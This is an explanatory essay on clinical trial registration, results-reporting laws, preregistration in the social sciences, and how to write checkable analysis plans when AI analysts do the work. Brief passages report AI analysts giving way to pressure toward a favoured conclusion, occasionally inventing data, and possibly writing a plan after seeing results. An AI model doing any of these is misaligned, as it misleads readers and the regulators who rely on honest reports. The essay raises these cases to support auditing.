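Journal editors acted before legislators did. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading general medical journals, would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it before the first patient enrolled. The rule costs almost nothing to run and gives researchers who want to publish a reason to register, but it has no power over a company that never intended to publish.

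The US Congress dealt with that case in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. According to the National Law Review, sponsors must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of a trial's primary completion date, which is the day the last patient is measured for the primary outcome. They must do so whether the results are good or bad, and even if the drug never reaches the market. A rule that took effect in January 2017 set out the details and also required sponsors to upload the protocol and the statistical analysis plan with the results. Readers can therefore compare the plan with the results, but only once both are finished. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science in Oxford, the law took practical effect with trials due after January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it.

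The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation dates from 2014 but began to apply only in 2022. Its Article 37 requires sponsors to post a summary of results, and a version for lay readers, in a registry called CTIS. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) explains that the agency maintains the registry, while the member states supervise the trials and enforce the law. The agency can therefore see every overdue trial but has no power to fine sponsors.

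The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for research on people, has the broadest requirements but the weakest enforcement. The 2024 revision requires researchers to register all medical research involving human participants before recruiting anyone, and to make negative and inconclusive results public. The association cannot punish researchers who ignore the declaration, so it relies on ethics committees and journals to enforce it.

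| Reform | Main duty | Sanction available |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule, 2005 | Register before the first patient enrols | Rejection of the paper |
| US law of 2007, with its rule in force from 2017 | Register, then post results within a year of primary completion | Public notice, daily fines, loss of federal grants |
| EU regulation, in application from 2022 | Post a summary of results and a lay summary within a year of the trial's end | Fines by national regulators |
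| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 revision | Register before recruitment and publish all results | None of its own |

### Compliance and penalties

The FDA (2026) found that sponsors had submitted no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the US law. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, reports a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. The two estimates differ because the law is hard to apply. FDA staff have to go through a trial's files to decide whether the law covers it, which is impractical for thousands of trials.

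Enforcement is also slow. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice and waits for the sponsor to correct the record. If the sponsor doesn't, the FDA reviews the case and may issue and publish a formal Notice of Noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to comply before it can be fined. The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, so a sponsor that failed to comply for a year after that deadline could in theory owe about $5.5 million.

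In practice, nobody has paid a fine. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The FDA sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*), bringing the total to at least ten in five and a half years.

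The few notices seem to have worked. The official list records a response letter for six of the first eight cases, between about four and ten months after the notice. UAEM, a campaign group that has petitioned the FDA to impose fines, also describes the notices as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The sponsors were mostly small companies and individual doctors, so it is hard to know whether a large company would have responded the same way.

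In March 2026 the FDA tried a cheaper method, messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results and asking them to check their own records. TranspariMED had proposed this approach and expects it to bring out hundreds of missing results. The lawyer Christopher Morten worried that it might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to impose fines.

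Europe has a similar but shorter history. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials whose results fell due under the new regulation. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, but had posted no substantive results for the other 98 (42%). Regulators had not been opening the posted files, and Bruckner's team found 47 that purported to contain results but lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients.

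Six months later, the EMA had begun to publish the share of due trials without results, which was below 10% (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). Sponsors now receive automatic reminders before, on and after the deadline, and national regulators receive lists of overdue trials. The official figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 42%. Regulators still do not appear to check what the uploaded documents contain, so some files that Bruckner's team would reject may be counted as results. The agency, unlike outsiders, also knows which sponsors have extensions.

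Regulators in seven large EU countries can fine a sponsor up to €250,000, but only over trials launched after January 2022, according to Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022). In May 2026, Bruckner was still asking when regulators would impose the first fine.

Companies post trial results more reliably than universities do, at least in France. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, of French trials that ended in 2021, 69% of those from the private sector had results in a registry within three years, against 21% from the public sector. Companies have more to hide, but they also have regulatory departments, licences to protect and staff whose job is to meet the deadline. A hospital doctor whose treatment failed is busy with patients and has nothing to gain from posting the result. Most missing results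 from universities are probably due to neglect, which reminders can help correct, though they may not work against concealment.

### Did registration make trials less positive?

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. If the underlying success rate had stayed the same, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 1 time in 2,000.

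None of the earlier investigators had registered their trials before publishing them, and all of the later ones had. The obvious explanation is that the earlier teams measured many outcomes and reported the most successful one as their main result, and that registration stopped later teams from doing this.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline in positive results and ruled some out. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo, so the decline was not due to more trials using an effective drug as the comparison, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Industry funding doesn't explain it either, because companies had contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials and would presumably have preferred positive results. Publication bias would have made the published trials look better, and researchers published nearly all trials of this size anyway.

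Their most telling evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant favourable result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in nearly half of these trials, which is close to the rate in the earlier ones. This shows how much room there was for selection, but it does not prove that the earlier teams selected their outcomes this way, since a trial with many secondary outcomes will often produce a favourable one by chance.

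The weakness of the comparison is that registration and date coincide exactly. Whatever else changed in heart research around 2000 fits the data equally well, and a good deal did change:

- **The treatments.** Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, for which hopes rested largely on observational studies. The earlier list includes beta-blockers and treatment for high blood pressure, which worked and then became ordinary care. A new drug had to improve on patients who were already taking them.
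- **The outcomes.** About half of the earlier trials measured a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent a death. Only four of the later ones did.
- **The reporting.** Fourteen of the later papers accounted for every patient in a flow diagram, against five of the earlier ones, and all of the later papers named their primary outcome, which seven of the earlier ones had failed to do.

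The change in outcomes explains little of the drop in trials finding a benefit. In a rough sorting of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later trials of the same kind. The change in treatments is harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody can rerun the beta-blocker trials under registration.

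Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Their investigators cannot have chosen a primary outcome with the registry in mind. At most, registration held them to a choice they had already made in a private protocol. Registration could still have had its effect this way, but the comparison then tests registration before publication, which is a weaker check than registration before the first patient enrolls.

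Large trials often fail to show a benefit in other areas of medicine too. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, heart trials did unusually well before 2000 (57%) and unusually badly afterwards (8%). Registration probably accounts for part of the drop, but 55 heart trials are too few to show that it accounts for all of it.

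### How ordinary trials register now

The institute's trials were large, expensive and closely watched. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 randomised trials published in 2024, across all specialties and journals. They counted a trial as registered in advance if it was registered before it started or less than 30 days afterwards.

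| What Cristea and colleagues found | Trials |
|---|---|
| Registered in advance, no substantive discrepancy in the primary outcome | 37 |
| Registered in advance, primary outcome differs between registry and paper | 24 |
| Registered in advance, primary outcome undeclared in the paper or too vague in the registry | 8 |
| Registered late | 27 |
| No registration mentioned | 28 |
| Openly unregistered | 4 |
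| Registration number belongs to another trial | 2 |

Researchers registered 53% of the trials in advance, and 35% of those had a discrepancy in what the primary outcome was or in how or when it was measured. A trial from 2024 had about a 28% chance of having a primary outcome that was registered beforehand and unchanged in the paper. The share with a discrepancy is close to the median that Goldacre and colleagues took from older audits, so two decades of registration have not obviously made researchers stick to what they register.

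Registration has become more common. An earlier estimate for trials published between 2005 and 2017 was 21%. When researchers registered late, the median delay was 632 days, by which time many of them could have seen results. Of the 60 trials without advance registration, 24 appeared in journals whose instructions required it. The editors' rule of 2005 relies on an editor checking two dates, and it seems no editor did so in these cases.

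One researcher extracted all the data, with no second reader to catch mistakes. The sample is also small, so the true share with a discrepancy could be anywhere from 24% to 47%. It covers health research of every kind, so these rates may not apply to trials that companies run to get a drug licensed.

### Psychology, economics and biology

Outside medicine, no law makes anyone preregister. Psychologists and economists took it up voluntarily, mostly after 2013, and the results are mixed.

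In the largest direct comparison in psychology, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, both of which would be expected if preregistration stopped p-hacking. They also had no fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

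This result is disappointing for supporters of preregistration, and self-selection does not explain it. Psychologists who volunteer to preregister are probably more careful than average, which should have produced a difference even if the plans did nothing. Sample size is a more plausible explanation, because larger studies are more likely to detect real effects, and a rise in true positives could have hidden a fall in false ones. Many of the plans were also too vague to rule much out.

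Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined the test statistics in 314 papers on randomised trials from 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking. Researchers who try different analyses and stop as soon as one passes the significance threshold produce too many p-values just below 0.05, and this excess is visible across a large collection of papers. Registration alone made no clear difference to the excess, but it was smaller in papers that also had a detailed analysis plan written in advance. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so this is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a registry entry alone leaves most of the analytic choices open.

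Preregistration has still spread quickly. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* that the number of papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading journals rose from 7 in 2017 to 190 in 2023. In their survey of 519 researchers, 86% had preregistered at least one study. Respondents trusted a significant result more if the test had been preregistered, and they mostly accepted departures from the plan if the authors explained them. Fewer than a quarter wanted preregistration to be compulsory.

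Preregistered papers deserve that extra credence only if someone reads the plans. When reviewing a paper, 70% of respondents check the preregistration at least some of the time and the other 30% never do. Respondents also disagreed about whose job it is to check. An author can therefore get some of the benefit of preregistering even if nobody reads the plan.

Economists also leave results unreported. A team at BITSS, a research transparency group in Berkeley, followed more than 5,000 hypotheses from the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. Eight to nine years after registration, the team could trace only 42% of them to a public result (Weech 2026, *Research-grade AI*). It could calculate this share only because the registry listed the hypotheses. Some of the rest presumably belong to experiments that ran out of money or never started, so 58% is an upper limit on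 the share whose results were suppressed.

The same team ran a randomised trial in which researchers who received a standard template for reporting results made more of them public. Like the effect of the reminders in Europe, this suggests that much of the problem is the tedium of writing up findings nobody is waiting for.

Preregistration can make published research more credible, but few life scientists use it yet, according to *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* (2026).

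### The case against preregistration, and the case for it

In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, the psychologist Luke Conway (2026) grants preregistration only a small role in quality control. Conway argues that advocates ask other researchers for evidence but have little to show that their own method produces better science, and the 193 matched pairs suggest that it may not. Conway objects most to how some advocates use preregistration to discount older work. For them, one failed preregistered replication can outweigh hundreds of earlier studies, although those studies may have been sound.

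Imai and colleagues cite other critics, who argue that a plan fixes which test a researcher will run but cannot improve the theory behind it, and that a precise test of a poor idea still wastes money. Plans also take time, and it is difficult to foresee every problem in a dataset. A significant share of the economists surveyed expected preregistration to reduce both creativity and the amount of research.

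Conway and the advocates of preregistration, including Daniël Lakens and colleagues, agree that its value depends on how much bias there was to begin with. Conway, however, thinks the replication crisis in psychology is largely a manufactured panic. Researchers could measure the bias in the antidepressant literature because the FDA kept a full set of results to compare with the journals. The literature looked 87% favourable when it should have looked about 50% favourable. Psychology has no such archive, which is one reason the argument there continues.

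The best defence of preregistration is that it lets readers see what researchers committed to and judge the result accordingly, even if researchers behave no better. Cristea and colleagues could identify 24 trials with altered primary outcomes because a registry held the originals. For the 28 trials that mentioned no registration, a reader cannot tell whether the outcomes were altered. Comparisons like the one with 193 pairs would miss this benefit because they measure whether registered studies produce different results.

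Preregistration helps only if someone compares the published report with the plan and the plan is specific enough to allow it. If neither condition is met, preregistration may do some harm, because readers trust the result more without reason. The small role Conway gives it in quality control seems too modest for drug trials, where a company can gain a great deal from one favourable result and the regulator has caught published reports that contradicted its own files. That role may be about right for an inexpensive laboratory study that another team can repeat next month.

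### What depends on people and what does not

Much of this record reflects human motives that an AI analyst would not much change. Results go unreported because a company fears for its share price or an academic has nothing to gain from publishing a failed trial. The sponsor decides whether to post a trial's results, and its reasons are the same whether a person or an AI ran the statistics. Fines and public notices work only on people and organisations, so a regime for AI analysts needs a named person who is responsible for each registration.

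AI might help when results go unreported through neglect. If a template led economists to report more, an AI system that fills in the template from the finished analysis should increase reporting further. It could also draft the overdue summaries that hospital doctors neglect to write, but it would not help when a sponsor wants to hide the result.

Selective reporting misleads readers equally whether a human or an AI does it, for example by presenting a favourable secondary outcome as the main result. The finding from economics should also apply to AI analysts, since a registration without a detailed plan leaves them the same choices it leaves humans.

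Registration dates offer less protection than they used to. A new trial has no data until patients enrol, so an auditor can check that the registration came first. Imai and colleagues point out that when the data already exist, it is difficult to verify that researchers registered before looking at them. An AI analyst is fast enough to run the analysis first and then write a flawless plan that predicts the result, with both files dated the same day. For existing data, an auditor therefore needs proof of when the analyst first had access.

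The 47 empty results documents in the European registry show that counting uploads is not enough to confirm that results were reported. Those documents were easy to recognise once opened, but an AI system can fill every field of a form with plausible text, including fields for which there are no data. The auditor therefore has to check the entries against the trial's own records.

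## Writing a plan that can be checked

An auditor can hold an analyst only to choices specified in the plan. But specifying choices takes time, and some are better made after the data are collected, so whoever writes the plan first has to decide how much to specify.

### What to fix and what to leave open

No plan can specify every analysis in advance. Olken imagines an economics paper with a main table and ten follow-up tables. Each table can come out positive, zero or negative, and the next question depends on the result. Covering every path would mean writing out 3^10, or 59,049, regressions in advance, nearly all of them for results that never happen. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, mention a 50-page paper whose 159-page plan still missed relevant analyses. Ten more plans, totalling 368 pages, had followed by 2020.

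For *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2021) surveyed social scientists about the time it takes to write a plan. Of those surveyed, 58% said they typically spent at least two weeks on one, and about a third said that writing a plan had delayed a project. Most still thought it worthwhile, and eight in ten said that drafting the plan had led them to improve the study.

*In Praise of Moderation*, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), recommends keeping plans short. They think that filling in the fields of the American Economic Association's registry usually secures the main benefits, and that more detail is worth the effort only in particular cases, such as subgroup analyses. They worry that demanding strict adherence would prevent some experiments. Their advice carried weight because they included editors of four economics journals, as the World Bank blog Development Impact pointed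 out.

An AI system can draft a 159-page plan in minutes, which weakens the objection that detailed plans take too much work to write. But somebody still has to read the plan, and a very long one can leave its author as much freedom as a vague one. Of the 195 plans that Ofosu and Posner examined, 8% listed more than 50 hypotheses, which lets an author choose afterwards which ones to write about. A bare registry entry is no better, because it leaves most of the choices open.

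A workable compromise is to fully specify the primary outcome, including every choice that could change the conclusion, and leave the rest open as long as the report labels it exploratory. Olken describes a similar approach. The drawback is that researchers in most fields can't afford a follow-up study to confirm the exploratory findings.

### Why the plan has to come before the data

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models a drug regulator who relies on a company's analyst. The analyst wants the company's drug approved whether or not it works, and can leave out results but cannot falsify the ones they report. The regulator cannot punish every missing result, because some experiments do fail to produce data and an outsider cannot tell whether a result was hidden or never existed.

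In the paper's example, a company may run the same drug experiment at two sites. Each site gives an estimate of the drug's effect with a standard error of 1. The regulator thinks that site 1 has a 90% chance of producing data and site 2 a 50% chance, while the analyst knows from the start which sites will produce data. The regulator will accept a 5% risk of approving a useless drug. The table shows how four possible rules perform.

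| Regulator's rule | Approves a useless drug | Approves a drug with a true effect of 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the company reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Approve only if both sites report and the pooled result passes | 2.3% | 40% |
| Test site 1 and ignore site 2 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Have the company name its sites in advance, then test exactly those | 4.8% | 72% |

The last rule is almost as good as the first at approving effective drugs, and it keeps the error rate under 5%. It works for the following reasons:

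1. Without a plan, the regulator can respond only to the results it receives. An analyst with data from both sites can submit site 1, site 2 or the two pooled, whichever looks best. Those three attempts raise the error rate from 5% to about 11% when both sites have data.
2. To prevent this, the regulator needs a rule under which reporting an extra result never hurts the company. That excludes the rule it would most like to use, which is to pool both sites if both have data and otherwise to test the one that does. A company with two results could pretend to have one.
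3. The regulator must therefore apply a single test to every company. If it insists on both sites, honest companies with one site fail. If it looks only at site 1, it wastes the data from site 2.
4. Now suppose the company must name its sites before it has any data. It does not yet know which site will look good, so it gains nothing by leaving one out, and naming a site that cannot deliver would guarantee failure. The company's best move is to tell the truth, and the regulator can fit the test to what it learns.

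The same message would be worthless if sent after the data arrived, because the company would name whichever sites had favourable results. The problem grows with the number of results. With ten possible sites, a regulator that tested whatever the company reported would approve a useless drug nearly half the time. If it instead required favourable results from all ten, it would approve even an effective drug less than 5% of the time.

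A company might still register both sites and then report only one. Kasy and Spiess prove that under the best rule, the company may choose any test with an error rate of at most 5% on the full data, and the regulator then assumes the worst about anything registered but unreported. Any milder assumption would reward some companies for hiding a result. Suppose site 1's estimate is 3.0 and the regulator treats a missing site 2 as zero. The pooled statistic is 3.0/√2, or 2.1, which passes the threshold of 1.64. If site 2 had returned −1.5, reporting both sites would have given 1.5/√2, or 1.1, and failed, so the company would do better to hide site 2.

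A team should register only what it can deliver. Kasy and Spiess apply the model to an experiment on two ways of paying people for a dull task. When both arms are certain to produce data, a standard test of the two together has a 50% chance of detecting an effect, compared with 52% for the best possible test. When one arm has a 50% chance of producing data and the other has a 70% chance, the best simple plan drops the first arm.

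The model leaves out the effort of writing plans and assumes that no one invents data, which AI analysts have occasionally done. In the model, the plan matters only because the analyst and the regulator want different things. If they shared the same aims, the regulator could leave the whole choice until the data were in. An AI analyst that follows a company's instructions counts as the company's analyst.

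### Defining the outcome

Most of the work in a plan goes into the primary outcome. Ying, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, list six elements that a complete definition needs:

- **Domain:** the aspect of health, such as depression.
- **Specific measurement:** the instrument or test that measures it.
- **Specific metric:** the form in which each patient's value enters the analysis, such as the change since the start of the trial.
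- **Cutoff:** the dividing line, if the analysis sorts patients into categories.
- **Variable type:** continuous or categorical.
- **Time point:** when the measurement counts.

To develop the list of six elements, two raters tried to define all 3,424 outcomes in 225 trials drawn at random from ClinicalTrials.gov, and the team revised the guidance whenever the raters met an outcome they could not define. All six elements describe a value for one patient. They don't cover how to compare the groups, so a plan also needs to specify the population, the method for handling missing data, the statistical model and the decision rule.

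A trial of a new antidepressant might register "improvement in depression" as its primary outcome. The investigators could measure it with the Hamilton scale, the Montgomery–Åsberg scale or a patient questionnaire called the PHQ-9. They could report the average change in score or the share of patients whose score at least halved, and they could report it at week 6, 8 or 12. They could include everyone who was randomised or only those who finished treatment, and they could replace a missing score with the patient's last known one or estimate it statistically. These choices allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 72, different analyses, and any of them would match the registration.

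The right-hand column of the next table leaves one.

| Part of the plan | Open to choice | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Depression | Severity of depressive symptoms |
| Measurement | Three scales | Total score on the ten-item Montgomery–Åsberg scale, as rated by a clinician who does not know the treatment |
| Metric | Two metrics | Score at the time point minus score before treatment |
| Cutoff | None or 50% | None |
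| Variable type | Continuous or categorical | Continuous |
| Time point | Week 6, 8 or 12 | Week 8: the visit nearest day 56, from day 49 to day 63, and the earlier one in a tie |
| Population | Two populations | Every randomised patient, in the group that chance assigned |
| Missing data | Two methods | Fifty imputed values per missing score, predicted from treatment group, starting score and earlier visits, with a stated random seed |
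| Model | Unstated | Linear regression of the change on treatment group, starting score and hospital |
| Decision rule | Unstated | "Benefit shown" if the estimate favours the drug and the two-sided p-value is below 0.05; otherwise "benefit not shown" |

Some patients will stop taking the drug or start another antidepressant, so the plan must also specify whether their later scores count. Otherwise the estimand is still open, and the plan can again be read in two ways. The investigators might add that week-8 scores count whatever else the patient has taken.

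The decision rule deserves as much care as the statistical model. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code gave way to pressure mostly where its plan lacked a decision rule. A rule that prescribes the wording "benefit not shown" also prevents the main conclusion from describing a p-value of 0.07 as a promising trend.

### What real plans leave out

Ofosu and Posner checked how specific plans are in practice by examining 195 that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016, mostly for field and survey experiments. At least two people coded each plan, using Olken's two-programmer test to judge whether a variable was clear.

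| Item | Share of plans that specified it |
|---|---|
| Treatment or main explanatory variable | 93% |
| Hypotheses | 90% |
| Primary outcome variable | 77% |
| Statistical model | 68% |
| Calculation of standard errors | 37% |
| Missing values or dropouts | 25% |
| Chance imbalances between groups | 20% |
| Participants who did not follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
| Outliers | 8% |

Researchers stated the idea they were testing precisely but were vague about what might go wrong. Just over half the plans had a clear hypothesis, outcome, treatment variable and model. In 44% of the plans, a reader could not tell how many control variables the analysis would include, often because the plan listed only broad categories such as "wealth" or "demographic characteristics".

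The gaps matter because researchers seem to follow specific rules. Every study whose plan had a rule for missing values, non-compliance or outliers followed it in the resulting paper. The sample comes from the first years of the practice, so today's plans may be better. Writing rules for such routine problems still looks like the easiest improvement available. A research group can write a set of default procedures once and adopt it in each new plan, but only 3% of the plans used such a set.

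### What an AI analyst adds to the plan

When an AI does the analysis, the model, the number of runs and the prompts are all worth registering. Plans for human statisticians don't usually record who does the work or how often they repeat it, but changing the AI model or running it again can change the answer. Changing the prompt can too. Bertran and colleagues were able to shift conclusions with a few sentences of instruction.

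The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers much of this. It is for experiments in which AI agents are the participants, but the choices are largely the same. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models' answers drift towards a number the models have just seen, as people's do. Combining nine models, three system prompts and a few other reasonable options gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models' answers drifted towards the number more than people's do, were unaffected by it or moved away from it.

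In the template, researchers record the date of access and the exact model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4", because companies change models without renaming them. They also record every prompt word for word, the settings that control randomness, and limits on length, time and retries. For pilot work, they report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for giving the expected answer.

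Researchers who plan to test robustness must list all the variants in advance and report every one. A staged design is acceptable if the plan sets its rules in advance. In Vaccaro's example, the plan specifies how much extra context the agents will receive if the task proves too hard in a pilot, with accuracy below 20%.

For the depression trial, the entries might read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
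|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact identifier and access date, with a named substitute in case the company withdraws it |
| Prompts | Full text of every instruction, including the system prompt |
| Tools | Named statistical software and package versions; no internet access |
| Number of runs | Five, each starting from a clean copy of the files |
| Combining the runs | Report all five estimates and use the median; if they differ beyond rounding, a statistician finds the cause first |
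| Stopping rule | Two hours per run; a run that crashes before giving an estimate restarts once; no other repeats |
| Deviations | The AI stops and asks a named statistician who has not seen results by treatment group |

The rule for combining runs can decide the outcome. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. At that rate, five runs would include at least one supportive verdict 41% of the time, but a supportive majority less than 1% of the time. A plan that calls for five runs without specifying how to combine them allows either rule. If the plan settles every choice, the runs should agree, so the rule matters mostly when the author has overlooked a choice.

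The named approver matters because an AI analyst can write a fluent justification for almost any change. If it could approve its own deviations, the plan would not constrain it. Naming the right AI model months ahead is also hard, and one proposal has researchers commit to a model that no company has yet released.

Vaccaro argues that low cost is the reason to preregister experiments, because researchers could make fewer attempts when each one was expensive. The argument is a reply to the view, for which Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro seems right about confirmatory claims. For everyday exploration with an AI analyst, a full template would take longer to fill in than the analysis takes to run, and an exploratory label is enough.

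### Testing a draft for ambiguity

Ofosu and Posner's coders had to imagine the two programmers. With AI analysts, the author of a plan can run the test for the price of a few sessions:

1. **Make a dummy dataset.** It should have the same columns as the real one and contain no information about the drug's effect. If outcome data already exist and the treatment groups are still hidden, the author can assign patients to fake groups at random, which Olken recommends for trying out code.
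2. **Add awkward cases.** Include a patient with two visits in week 8, one with no starting score, one who received the wrong tablets and one whose score is above the scale's maximum.
3. **Give the plan and the data to several AI analysts.** Use fresh sessions and at least two different models. Tell them to follow the plan without asking questions and to list every decision that it left to them.
4. **Compare the results in detail.** Check the number of patients, each patient's outcome value, the estimate, its standard error and the verdict. Two analysts can agree on the estimate by luck while disagreeing about forty patients.
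5. **Fix the wording and repeat.** Each disagreement needs a new sentence in the plan. The author then runs the test again with new sessions, because the old ones have already seen the answer.

This produces sentences like the tie-breaking rule for week 8 in the depression plan. Hardly anyone would think to include that rule unprompted, but without it, one analyst might use the first visit and another might average the two.

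The plan's rules for reaching a verdict need a separate test. The author can make up several results, including a p-value of 0.051 and a significant effect in the wrong direction, and ask each analyst what verdict they would reach for each one under the plan.

Disagreement between runs proves that a draft is ambiguous, but runs can also agree on an ambiguous draft. Runs of one model may all fill a gap in the same way, which is why the test needs different models. A human statistician should read the final draft too, since an auditor will later have to interpret it without knowing how any model tends to fill gaps. The dummy data also contain only the problems the author thought to include.

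These sessions belong in the pilot history. They do no harm to the error rate, because none of the analysts saw a real result.

### Can a plan be tuned in advance?

A plan can be perfectly clear and still favour one side. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz (2026) argues that this can happen even with the plan advocates of preregistration want, one so complete that it leaves the researcher no discretion. Results still depend on small choices of design and analysis. Experienced researchers often know which way each choice pushes the result, so they can register the favourable ones, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

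One of his examples is the choice of placebo. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients on a sugar pill can guess that they are not getting the drug. A placebo that also dries the mouth would remove that clue and might shrink the measured benefit, but a company that registers a trial with the sugar pill has broken no rule. Another is a sponsor that works out which patients benefit most and enrols only those.

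Maziarz is mainly concerned with whole fields. Journals prefer novel findings, so each team has a reason to register a slightly different design from the last one. The literature will then fill up with contradictions even if every study is honest. AI makes it easier to vary the design, because a sponsor could have an AI analyst try thousands of plans on data from earlier trials and register the one most likely to favor its drug.

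The objection is correct, but it applies to some kinds of tuning much more than others. If a drug does nothing, a fixed and valid test on new patients still produces a false positive only 5% of the time, however carefully the company chose the test. Kasy and Spiess expect the company to pick the plan most likely to succeed, and in their model the regulator welcomes this, because a test that is better at detecting real effects serves both of them. Tuning does harm when it changes what the trial measures, as when a sugar pill lets patients guess their treatment. That change can't be detected from the p-value.

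Selecting patients is less serious than Maziarz suggests. If a trial openly enrols only patients with a certain biomarker, it answers a narrower question, and a regulator can limit approval to those patients. Readers are misled only if someone applies the result to everybody.

When the data already exist, the 5% guarantee no longer holds if the researcher ran the analysis before registering it. Vaccaro addresses this with the pilot history. A researcher can still lie about pilots, but a false statement is easier to prove than an unspoken intention, particularly if the AI's logs survive.

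A regulator or an independent panel can set the outcome and the comparison instead of the interested party, and many areas of medicine already have conventions about both. Researchers can also register a multiverse analysis, with a fixed list of reasonable specifications and a rule for combining them, so that favouring one specification has little effect. Maziarz counts multiverse methods among the promising alternatives to preregistration, but the two work better together, because researchers can tune an unregistered list of specifications to get the result they want.

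### Declaring a deviation

Even a well-tested plan will not cover everything that happens during a study. Olken describes a study of school scholarships in Kenya in which lightning struck a school, some local people blamed the charity running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers had good reason to analyse the remaining schools separately, but they could not have foreseen that reason when planning the study.

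Most deviations are less dramatic, and authors rarely declare them. Ofosu and Posner compared 93 of the plans they studied with the resulting papers. Fourteen papers used a different statistical model from the one in the plan, and only one acknowledged the change. Of the papers that tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, 82% did not mention this.

A useful declaration gives:

- what the plan specified and what the analyst did instead;
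- the reason for the change;
- whether anyone, including the AI, had seen results by treatment group when the decision was made;
- who approved it;
- the result of the planned analysis, next to the new one.

The last item protects readers most, because they can ignore the new analysis if the reason does not convince them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a short public report, separate from the paper, that gives the results of the planned analyses as far as possible and explains any gaps. This is extra work for a human team, but an AI analyst can produce the report routinely, so a plan for an AI analyst should require it.

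### Valid inference after a deviation

Declaring a deviation from the plan doesn't by itself make its p-value valid. An unplanned estimate that is reported only under some results has a different distribution from one that is always reported. Sarfati and Vilfort show when the ordinary calculation still holds and how to correct it otherwise. They ask researchers to describe the deviation set, which is all the results that would have led them to report the unplanned analysis.

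| What prompted the deviation | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the results | An error in the plan, a new statistical method, a lightning strike | None |
| Results from separate data | A pilot study on other people, or one half of a split sample | None |
| The result of a planned analysis | Pooling two treatments because neither worked alone | Needed if the two estimates are correlated |
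| The new result itself | Reporting a subgroup because it was significant | Needed |

A robustness check that analysts run only after a success is much less independent than it looks. Suppose a drug affects neither of two outcomes, and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5. An analyst looks at the second outcome only if the first significantly favours the drug. When that happens by chance, the second estimate will also favour the drug, by about 1.2 standard errors on average. It will do so significantly about 18% of the time, rather than the 2.5% given by the ordinary calculation.

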